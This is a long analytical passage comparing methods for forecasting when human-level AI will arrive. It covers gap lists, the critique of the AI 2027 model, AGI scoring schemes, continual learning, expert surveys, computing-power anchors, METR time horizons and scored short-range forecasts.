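*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examined the code in mid-2025 and found that the simulation never used the RE-Bench data. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, and it reached 1.5 in 2026. But the code used dates that each forecaster had set by hand, which differed considerably from the curve. Lifland told titotal that the curve had "informed" his dates.

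The S-shaped curve also depended on a guess about the maximum at which it levels off, which is hard to estimate from scores in the early part of the curve. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a maximum of about 2.0 and reported that values between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. titotal pointed out that with a maximum of 1.4, the curve would never reach 1.5. When he used a program to choose the maximum, the result was a value that AI had almost reached already.

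titotal had less to say about the gaps themselves, but his main complaint was fundamental. They are guesses about a technology that does not exist, so there is no good way to validate them. He also found an inconsistency. Lifland based his estimate for engineering complexity on a doubling time of three months for the length of task AI can do. In the version of the model where each doubling is quicker than the last, titotal calculated that it would already have fallen to about 1.2 months by that stage.

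titotal's most important finding for the dates concerns the assumed speedup of research. He puts Lifland's median wait for a RE-Bench score of 1.5 at 1.8 years. Adding 42.5 months to that leads from April 2025 to about August 2030. In the simulation without any speedup, the median was four years later than the published December 2028, so around the end of 2032. It is later than simple addition suggests mainly because of the long upper tails and a slowdown in computing power and hiring that the model assumes from about 2028. With the speedup, the median falls back to 2028. One assumption that isn't on the gap list therefore moved the date by four years, while Lifland's largest single gap was 18 months.

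titotal then ran the simpler model's speedup formula backwards from 2025. It implied that progress in algorithms was already about two thirds faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made it 3 to 30% faster. This was a fair test, and the formula failed it.

Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, his co-author on the scenario. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They accepted that a graph they had publicised did not represent typical runs of the model, and that RE-Bench perhaps should not be in the method. It was partly left over from a version they had built before better data on task length appeared. They defended their assumption about the maximum score, arguing that a curve that levels off near 0.5 must be wrong because sample solutions already score 1.0. They were right about this, but it doesn't justify their own curve, which the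 simulation never used.

The wider dispute was over whether to act on models that rely on intuition. Before anyone acts on a model, titotal wants it to have either a strong theoretical justification or a good fit to past data. Lifland answered that forecasters can't yet get such data for many factors that matter, that leaving those factors out would be worse, and that his was the "least bad" model available. When another reader suggested that the forecasters had tuned the details to match their intuitions, Lifland said he had tried not to, but agreed that having so many free parameters was a reason for distrust. The gap estimates therefore seem best read as the organised opinions of informed people, which the simulation makes consistent without adding evidence for them.

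### What replaced the list

Lifland first revised the model and kept the gaps. His median moved from December 2028 to March 2030, mostly because he allowed for research getting harder as the easy improvements run out. In December 2025 he and his colleagues also disclosed a bug in the original code that had exaggerated the speedup. In one example, progress at the halfway point to a superhuman coder should have been 1.87 times the normal pace, but the code gave 3.06. Correcting the bug moved the median by about nine months.

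That month, AI Futures Project published the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which has no gap list. It extends the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by the evaluation organisation METR, and adjusts it for computing power, staff and automated research. With median settings, it gave December 2031 for a superhuman coder. The simpler of the two *AI 2027* models had given January 2027 or September 2028, depending on the shape of the trend.

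In the new model's breakdown of the larger difference, about two of the five years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder arrives. Slower growth in computing power and staff added one year, the computing power that experiments need added another, and new estimates for other settings added the last. These changes concern the pace of research, and none came from discovering that a particular gap was harder than it looked.

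Lifland still allowed for unlisted gaps, but outside the model. He moved his median for an automated coder, a somewhat easier milestone, from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown limitations of the model and possible shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, from December 2028 to 2030, and now thought the later date looked more accurate. This is one forecaster's judgement of his own forecast, but it is consistent with the experiments on incomplete lists.

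Progress in 2026 then brought the dates forward again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, AI Futures Project estimated that events had moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace since its publication. So the scenario has held up better than titotal's critique of its model might suggest, although the critique was about the justification for the dates.

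### Besiroglu's count of capabilities

Tamay Besiroglu used a much coarser list in the April 2025 interview with Patel. He counted three big capabilities that AI had gained in about ten years: playing complex games, using language, and abstract reasoning together with coding and perhaps mathematics. The computing power used to train the largest models grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude over the same period, so AI gained about one capability every three years, or one for every three orders of magnitude.

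He then named three abilities AI might still need to match people at remote work: staying coherent over very long tasks, acting with agency and autonomy, and understanding images, sound and other inputs as fully as a person does. He estimated that companies could increase computing power by only another three or four orders of magnitude before data centres, power plants and chip factories took a sizeable share of world output.

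The two versions of the count lead to very different conclusions:

| Capabilities still missing | Date at one every three years | Growth in computing power needed | Within the three or four orders left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2028 | 1,000-fold | Yes |
| Two | 2031 | 1,000,000-fold | No |
| Three | 2034 | 1,000,000,000-fold | No |

AI gains all three capabilities by 2034 if progress depends on time. If it depends on computing power, AI gains only one by then, and the other two must wait for the world economy to grow or chips to improve. Ege Erdil, Besiroglu's co-founder, expected AI that can do everything a remote worker does around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it about five years earlier. Both dates are much later than 2034, so the limit on computing power matters a great deal to their view.

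A rough calculation shows how the forecasters could arrive at their dates. Three capabilities need nine orders of magnitude in total. At about one order of magnitude a year, the first three or four take until late 2028, which leaves five or six. If each of those takes two years, the last capability arrives around 2040, and if each takes three years, around 2045. The two- and three-year figures are invented, so the match with the forecasters' dates shows only that their arithmetic can work.

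Matthew Barnett, who founded Mechanize with Besiroglu and Erdil, thinks that only one or two hurdles remain. On the calendar version, that means 2028 or 2031. On the computing version, the remaining growth is enough to clear one hurdle but not two. Colleagues who know each other's arguments well can disagree by a decade or more because they count the remaining gaps differently.

Three past events are also too few to establish a pace. If capabilities arrive at random at a constant average rate, three in ten years gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 16 years for the average wait between them. Three more would then take between three and 48 years on average. Besiroglu measured the growth in computing power from AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, so the period was closer to 13 years than ten, and each capability took an average of more than four years.

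The count also depends on how its author groups abilities. Besiroglu counted reasoning, coding and mathematics as one capability. Counting them separately would give five in ten years, or one every two years, but he would then have to split the missing capabilities just as finely. The same problem affected the Median Group's count of insights.

Patel raised a different objection, which he credited to a friend called Leopold, that current models may already be small general intelligences held back because developers give them too little information about a job and too little training on everyday software. He argued that removing these obstacles should be easier than creating new capabilities. Besiroglu, like Erdil, answered that AlphaZero would not have become a general intelligence if developers had simply trained it on text. Reasoning training partly supports Patel, since a developer adding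 it in 2024 did not need another thousandfold increase in computing power.

### The three named gaps in 2026

Besiroglu said he would change his mind if an AI could play an arbitrary new game from the online shop Steam to the end, provided the game was released after the AI's training ended and had no tutorials on the internet. Two results from 2026 each meet only half of this test. GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed, which is long, but the internet is full of advice about it. GPT-6 Astra worked out nearly all the unfamiliar games in the third ARC benchmark without instructions, but those games are small. Together, these results show much more agency than Claude had when it got stuck in Mount Moon.

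Coherence over long tasks has probably improved as well, although the three weeks that copies of ChatGPT spent on separate conjectures did not require one long plan. Sharma's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in February 2026 that AI could plan over short periods but not over long ones as people do. The strongest results came months later, so his remark may already be somewhat out of date.

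There is less evidence for full multimodal understanding, because abstract games and written proofs hardly test whether a model can follow a video call or navigate a cluttered screen. In the same talk, Hassabis expected significant breakthroughs in robotics within two to three years, from models that understand vision and the physical world. This implies that he considered current models' understanding insufficient.

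None of the three gaps has clearly closed, but at least two narrowed considerably within eighteen months. In Besiroglu's calendar version, they close one after another over nine years. If two are closing at the same time, 2034 is too late a date for this list, unless the last part of each gap proves much harder to close than the first.

Besiroglu also named a test that doesn't depend on a list of missing capabilities: OpenAI's revenue. He would not be very surprised if it reached $100 billion, but $500 billion would change his view considerably. Revenue reflects what customers will pay for AI to do in practice, including abilities that no benchmark covers. But it also depends on prices and competition, so it can't show which gap has closed.

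### A percentage score for AGI

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), turned a gap list into a score. They defined AGI as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult across cognitive abilities. From a long-established psychological theory of human intelligence they took ten abilities and gave each a weight of 10%:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
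- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- processing images
- processing sound
- speed

On this scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got 0% for storing long-term memories, so it averaged 63% on the other nine abilities.

Unlike Marcus's list, this one covers only abilities that people have, and it records partial progress. It also comes from a theory about people, which reduces the temptation to list whatever current AI does badly. But GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean that 57% of the work is done. The score rose 30 points between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 12 points a year. At that pace, it would reach 100% in early 2029. This assumes that the last 43 points are no harder to gain than the previous 30, although ten of them belong to an ability on which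 both models scored zero.

Adam Khoja, one of the definition's authors, and Laura Hiscott instead forecast the date by sorting the remaining gaps into three classes, based on the kind of work each needs. Routine engineering means more of what AI companies already do. A standard breakthrough is a new idea of the sort the field produces every few years. A paradigm shift would replace the basic approach. They judged that most of the gaps need routine engineering and that storing long-term memories needs a standard breakthrough, and they saw no clear need for a paradigm shift. On this basis they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

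The main problem with a simple count is that it gives minor gaps the same weight as gaps that need a breakthrough. Their classes separate the two. If routine work on the other gaps proceeds in parallel, the date depends mostly on memory, the one gap that needs a breakthrough, so their forecast is close to a forecast for memory alone, with some allowance for delays elsewhere.

The two probabilities also imply that the yearly chance of AGI rises. Reaching 50% in a little over three years corresponds to about 20% a year, while going from 50% to 80% in the next two years requires about 37% a year, given that AGI has not arrived by then. Russell's view that breakthroughs are unpredictable would suggest that the missing one is equally likely to come in any year, so Khoja and Hiscott are not treating it that way. A rising chance makes sense if companies are steadily increasing their efforts on the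 problem, but less sense if nobody knows what idea is missing. The weakest step in the forecast is the classification of gaps. Researchers in 2015 would hardly have classed common sense as routine engineering, yet much of the progress on it came from scaling.

Fares Fourati, in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), objects to the averaging. In an ordinary average, excellent mathematics can make up for having no memory, but an employee who forgets everything overnight is not made whole by being good at algebra. He uses a family of averages instead:

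M(p) = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p),

where x₁ to x₁₀ are the ten scores. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak scores count for more. Near p = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. Fourati averages the results over this range and gives GPT-5 about 24%.

For a simplified GPT-5 with nine scores of 63% and one of zero, the average is 57% at p = 1, 51% at p = 0.5, 22% at p = 0.1, and zero at p = 0. Fourati is right that the ordinary average is misleading if human-level work needs every ability. A model with full marks on nine abilities and no long-term memory would score 90%, which seems close to human level, yet it could not learn a job over several months.

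His measure is hard to use for forecasting, though, because it is very sensitive to the weakest score. Suppose the simplified model improved at storing memories from 0% to 20%. The ordinary average would rise by only two points, to 59%, but the geometric mean would jump from zero to 56%. A forecaster who extended a trend in Fourati's score would see slow progress for years and then a sudden jump that couldn't be predicted from the earlier scores. With either measure, the forecaster still has to estimate how long the weakest ability will stay weak, as Khoja and Hiscott tried to do.

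The scores are also more than a year old. Astra's success at unfamiliar games suggests that reasoning about new problems has improved since GPT-5, but the ARC results don't convert into points on this scale. With equal weights, a later model that still stores nothing can't score above 90%.

### Continual learning

The ability behind that zero is usually called continual learning, and people who make gap lists now name it more often than any other. Hassabis described current models, whose connections stay fixed after training, as "kind of frozen and put out into the world", according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). If training simply continues, a network tends to overwrite what it learned before as it adjusts its connections to fit new material, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

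Hassabis counts continual learning, consistency and long-term planning among the conditions for AGI. In February 2026 he expected AGI within five to eight years, or between 2031 and 2034. A month earlier he had told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that continual learning "has not been cracked yet" and that AGI might need one or two more big breakthroughs. He said it remained to be seen whether scaling existing ideas would be enough, though if pushed he leaned towards needing new ones, and his company was working on both scaling and new ideas.

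Patel and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also consider continual learning necessary. Patel compares current models to a music student who gets one attempt at the saxophone before the teacher sends them away and writes notes for the next student. Even the best notes would not let a beginner play well on the first try. People become useful at work because they build up context, notice their own mistakes and improve with practice, and he doubts that written instructions can replace this.

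Kokotajlo is less sure that the gap will delay progress. In the December 2025 account by AI Futures Project, he says he has been "very unimpressed" by talk of fundamental limits, because AI overcame one supposed limit after another during the previous decade. Two still seem plausible to him, continual learning and the amount of data that models need. He wouldn't be surprised if AI had so far covered only a small part of the distance to human level, or if it covered the rest within a few years.

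But he also describes ways around the gap. A model could keep a very large collection of files and consult them as needed. Its developers could update its connections at regular intervals, or quickly build a new training environment for each kind of work. A company could also pool the experience of thousands of copies working at the same time, which would partly make up for how little each copy learns from one example. Kokotajlo claims only that these methods, none of which requires a model to learn as a person does, might be enough to automate AI research, which is a smaller goal than AGI. He expects automated research to produce the missing idea soon afterwards. If he is right, continual learning could be necessary for AGI without delaying it much.

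Astra's ARC results give some support to the idea of a workaround, because better record-keeping raised its score to nearly 100% without changing its connections. But each game is short, with little relevant history. A person in a new job learns from thousands of small events over months, and much of what they learn, such as how a particular client likes to be treated, is hard to write down. Hassabis also wants models to use their context more efficiently and store only what is important. That would make record-keeping more practical, but the model would still have to predict what will turn out to be important.

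Others want to change the training. Rich Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from experience. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulation, so whatever a system learns in advance will need constant correction. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind the continual backprop algorithm. He also estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

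Continual backprop repeatedly resets a small number of the least useful units in a network while the rest go on learning. In tests that Sutton and others published in *Nature* in 2024, it kept networks from gradually losing their ability to learn new things. Losing that ability is a different problem from forgetting old things, and the networks were far smaller than a leading language model. The two founders also have a company to promote. Their confidence shows that respected researchers see a route, but it doesn't yet demonstrate that a large model can learn on the job for months and keep its other abilities.

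Forecasters who agree that current models lack continual learning can expect very different delays. Someone who thinks files and frequent updates are enough may expect months of engineering. Khoja and Hiscott expect an ordinary breakthrough, and Sutton thinks most of intelligence is still missing. The history of common sense supports the first view, because a general method overcame an obstacle that targeted research had not. But scaling, which closed many of the other gaps, has been under way since 2018 without giving deployed models lasting memories of their own.

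## How gap lists compare with other ways of forecasting

A method that doesn't start from missing abilities might avoid disputes like the one over continual learning. Forecasters have mainly tried three such methods: asking researchers for a date, estimating how much computing power human-level AI needs, and extending a measured trend. It's too early to know whether the resulting dates for human-level AI are right, but the people who used these methods also made shorter-term forecasts, or relied on assumptions, that we can check.

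### Asking researchers for a date

The survey that asked about 32 milestones in 2016 also asked for a date for human-level AI, and its organisers have repeated that question three times. It defines the goal as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this a very high bar, because it covers all tasks and not only intellectual ones. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) lists the years by which researchers gave it an even chance:

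| Answers collected | Even chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 (published September 2026) | 2042 | 18 |

The date from the 2016 survey comes from averaging curves fitted to everyone's answers, so it is five years later than the date implied by the 40-year median for a single wording of the question.

No error can be calculated for these dates, since even the earliest is 16 years away. The date moved two years earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 12 years earlier in the single year after that. The later surveys were large, with 2,778 respondents in October 2023 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*), so chance in sampling is unlikely to explain the jump. A researcher who expects the next survey to give an earlier date again has reason to give an earlier date now.

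The wording of a survey question affects the forecast even more than the year it is asked. When the 2024 survey asked when machines would be able to automate every occupation, the even-chance date was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. That difference is almost three times the shift in the main date over all four rounds. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Portfolio reports that the organisers don't know why they are so far apart.

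The 2024 sample also has problems. Grace's team wrote to 19,874 addresses, got replies from 10%, and analysed 1,580 of the replies. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where the team found its names. On the other hand, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

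One of the survey's mathematics forecasts may already have failed. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that the researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians are still checking it, which could take years. If the solution is correct, the median was about 28 years too late, similar to the large misses in mathematics from 2016.

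### Counting computing power

Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published her report on "biological anchors" in 2020. She asked how much computing power it would take to train a human-level system and when a company would be able to afford it. She answered the first question by weighting and combining several comparisons with biology. One was based on the computing power of a human brain. The most extreme was based on all the computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history, about 10^45 operations, compared with about 10^23 for training GPT-3.

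For the second question she projected the growth of effective computing power, which is the amount of computation a company can buy multiplied by how efficiently its algorithms use it. If the goal requires R times as much as today and the effective amount grows by a factor g each year, the wait is

t = log R / log g.

Cotra's median forecast was the early 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) examines what went wrong with the forecast. Her projections for spending and the price of computation were close to what happened, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient a year, while Epoch AI later estimated about 200%.

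Astral Codex Ten describes the distance as roughly twelve orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI estimates that computation grew 3.6-fold a year. If algorithms improve by 30% a year, effective computing power grows 4.7-fold a year and covers the distance in 18 years. If they improve by 200% a year, it grows 10.8-fold and takes less than 12 years. In 2025 John Crox put the newer estimates into a version of Tom Davidson's model, which allows for AI speeding up its own development, and the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

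Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part she had studied least. Her main source covered image recognition, where the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She lowered this rate, partly because she thought a human-level system might need progress on several partly independent problems, such as vision, language and motor control. A short gap list therefore helped to make a computing-power forecast slower. Without her adjustment, the illustrative wait would be 15 years, so the adjustment explains only about half of the difference.

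Astral Codex Ten calls the forecast about twenty years too late, based on what forecasters believe now. Nobody knows the true error because human-level AI has not arrived. The 200% estimate is also very uncertain. The retrospective does establish that Cotra's model was overconfident. She gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast, partly because she used single values for quantities she could have given as ranges, as the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out.

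In the comments on the Astral Codex Ten retrospective, a reader suggested that social pressure had determined Cotra's answer in advance, and that if her estimate for algorithms had been different, she would have changed other inputs to compensate. The reader noted that when she later moved her date to 2040, she changed about five things, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. The reply was that only one suitable study of algorithms existed in 2020, so she had little choice about that estimate. This is a good defence of the algorithms estimate, but not of the whole model, which had enough adjustable parts to produce quite different dates.

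### Extending METR's time horizons

METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

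A forecaster can extend the trend using a doubling time, but the doubling time depends on the starting year. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put it at about 196 days for all models since 2019 and 89 days for those since 2024. The same table gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, a horizon of 60 minutes. At the slower pace, the best model nine months later would have had a horizon of about 160 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a horizon of 320 minutes. METR corrected its method in March and lowered recent values by up to 20%, but even with that correction, the forecast from the slower trend would have been too low by a factor of at least 1.6.

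This isn't a completely fair test of the faster trend, because METR fitted it to some of the same models. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would continue or fall back, so his forecasts were often halfway between the two. The faster pace continued. A trend method can look very accurate or clearly too slow depending on which pace the forecaster extrapolates, and that choice couldn't be settled from the data available at the time.

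METR then ran out of hard enough tasks. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, it fails too few to show where its limit lies. Forecasters can still extend the trend line, but they can't use these tasks to check whether AI progress still follows it.

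### Forecasts for the next year or two

Short-range forecasts are the easiest to score. At the start of 2025 the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict where AI would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and AI Futures Project:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI engineering | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
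| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast did well on the four benchmarks scored in percentages, missing by an average of ten points when scores rose by 26 to 48 points. The forecasters had some help, because OpenAI's o3 had raised FrontierMath to 24% and SWE-bench Verified to 71.7% by the time the organisers updated the starting values.

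The forecasters did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Many expected revenue to double or triple. The starting value for revenue was out of date, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. The survey also asked for the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in several areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to all three questions. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters, but the score can be compared with the 0.21 that Levermore calculated for the 2016 milestones.

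Accurate benchmark forecasts did not show who was right about human-level AI. Half of the participants expected human-level AI, defined as in the researcher surveys, by 2030, and scored about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI explains that someone may expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but still expect a long wait for human-level AI, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. Cotra came third out of 421, although the long-range date she gave in 2020 now looks much too late.

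The scenario *AI 2027* also included numerical predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) concluded that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The largest surprise was SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was expected to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

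The overall grade depends on the averaging method. The median pace across the 15 individual predictions is 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, so AI Futures Project averaged over categories instead. METR's 80% horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the project's model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. It moved at 0.66 times the pace of the project's published curve, which contained an error. AI Futures Project also graded itself poorly on how much AI speeds up research, but said in the comments that this grade was arguably too harsh, because it had overestimated the speedup at the start of 2025, which made later progress look smaller.

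The scenario's revenue forecast for September 2026 was too low. It had the largest AI company bringing in $38 billion a year, while Todd puts Anthropic's revenue at around $65 billion.

Todd also reviews forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, a panel he joined in August 2025. Most panellists expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and they had $100 billion by July. Todd expected a best score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected. The best score was already 40% a year before that date, and it was 94% by September 2026. He also lists forecasts that were accurate, including that AI would not yet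 have large effects on employment or GDP.

AI Digest's participants forecast a score of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, while most of the panel expected less than 32% for the end of 2026. Both groups were making short-range forecasts of scores on the same benchmark, so the difference in accuracy comes from the forecasters and their assumptions about the pace of progress, not the method.

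Some records are hard to compare with any of these. The annual State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025. Readers can't judge the 48% hit rate without a probability for each prediction, because they don't know how bold the predictions were.

Even detailed trend models can fail within months. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) responded to a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. The forecasters calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive model from August had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. METR's range for the total speedup was wide, from 1.3 to 3, so the miss may be smaller than it looks. The forecasters still moved their dates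 earlier in response, and all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

### The gap judgement inside a trend

A trend line has no mark on it for human-level AI, so the forecaster has to choose one. Let H be today's time horizon, H* the horizon that the goal requires, and D the doubling time. The wait is

t = D × log₂(H*/H).

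H and D come from measurements, but H* comes from a judgement about what AI still has to be able to do. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours, counts a year as 2,000 working hours, and assumes a constant doubling time.

| Horizon required | Wait if the horizon doubles every 89 days | Wait if it doubles every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 0.8 years | 1.8 years |
| One year | 1.7 years | 3.7 years |
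| Three years | 2.1 years | 4.6 years |
| Ten years | 2.5 years | 5.5 years |

Daniel Kokotajlo first required a horizon of three years for an automated coder and later cut this to one. That change alone makes the forecast date about five months earlier at the faster pace and ten months earlier at the slower one, without any new measurement of AI. A forecaster who requires a horizon of one or three years allows for much the same difficulties as Lifland and Jurkovic's gap list, but combines them into a single number, so nobody can examine them separately.

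Because the trend is exponential, the hidden judgement affects the forecast less than it might seem to. Requiring ten years of work instead of one month adds less than two years at the faster pace, and the choice between the two doubling times often matters more. This assumes that a longer horizon is all that is missing. If METR's tasks leave out something that real work requires, such as remembering what a client said months ago, AI could have a very long horizon on those tasks and still not qualify.

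The forecasters who rely most on the method acknowledge this. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define an automated coder as AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They write that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to this, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether each doubling will come faster than the last, which can change the date enormously. They therefore now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. This measure is closer to the definition, but someone still has to decide how large a speedup amounts to an automated coder.

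An exchange between readers on Astral Codex Ten has the same structure. One participant said the horizon was about six hours and doubling every five months, and concluded that in five years AI would handle tasks of months to years, "which seems like enough time to do most things that humans do". The predicted task length extrapolates a measurement, but the quoted clause is a judgement about which capabilities would still be missing. Another participant responded to that judgement by asking whether AGI was then just the current models with longer tasks.

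Erdil (2025) makes the general objection in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. People who expect human-level AI soon usually point to how far AI has come and how little seems to be left, but it is unclear what quantity they are extrapolating. No benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work. The share of US income that goes to workers is a relevant measure, but its trend would put automation a century or more away. He thinks most people are extrapolating from their sense of how impressive AI is, and nobody knows how impressive it has to be before it can do a whole remote job.

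Erdil prefers revenue, especially that of the chip maker Nvidia, but he needs a threshold too. He starts from US wages for jobs that people can do from home, about $7.4 trillion a year, and multiplies by four to cover the world. He then lowers that $30 trillion to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a constant percentage, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. If it kept rising by the same amount each quarter, as it had since early 2023, it would take about 250 years. Erdil expects something in between and settles on about 20 years.

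Erdil's threshold is at least explicit, and it is based on wages rather than impressions. But equating one company's sales with the value of all remote work is a large assumption. The shape of the curve matters even more, since his estimates from the same data ranged from eight years to centuries depending on the curve. AI companies' revenue has so far shown little sign of the slowdown he expected. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025, to $30.4 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed three times that by July 2026. Eighteen months of fast growth can't refute a twenty-year forecast, especially as Erdil gave a 30% chance to full automation within ten years.

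### What each method can answer

The methods are partly answers to different questions:

| Method | How fast is AI improving? | Which abilities come first? | What is still missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap lists | Only with separate estimates of each wait | Only if the author ranks the gaps | Yes, but incompletely |
| Expert surveys | Yes, but wording can move the date by decades | Little evidence of skill in the 2016 milestones | Not from a date alone |
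| Computing-power models | Yes, if the growth rates are right | No | No |
| Time horizons | Yes, up to about 16 hours | Shorter tasks before longer ones | No |
| Short-range benchmark forecasts | Yes, over a year or two | Among the abilities tested | Only gaps that have a test |

Short-range forecasts have the best record on the pace of progress, where undated lists have no record at all. The lists have the best record on identifying the remaining obstacles, and short-range forecasts have none. Nobody in 2025 could have used METR's trend to predict that a model would forget what it learned at work, and a benchmark forecast could have shown this only if somebody had built a test for it. A forecaster who wants a date for human-level AI has to estimate both the pace and the obstacles, so the choice of method is often a choice between expressing judgements about gaps in a list, in the weights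 of a forecasting model, or in a threshold.

The methods' forecast dates can't be compared fairly yet. Cotra's date (the 2050s), the surveys' (2042) and Erdil's (the mid-2040s) are all well in the future. They also concern different events, since the surveys include physical work and Erdil's date does not. Even once these events happen, each method will have been tested only once, which isn't enough to show whether the dates by which a forecaster gives a 50% chance are reliable.

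Until then, the evidence will also be lopsided, because it can show that a forecast was too early but not that it was too late. If no superhuman AI researcher exists at the end of 2027, Lifland and colleagues' forecast will have been too early. But nobody can show that a forecast of 2061 is too late until human-level AI arrives.
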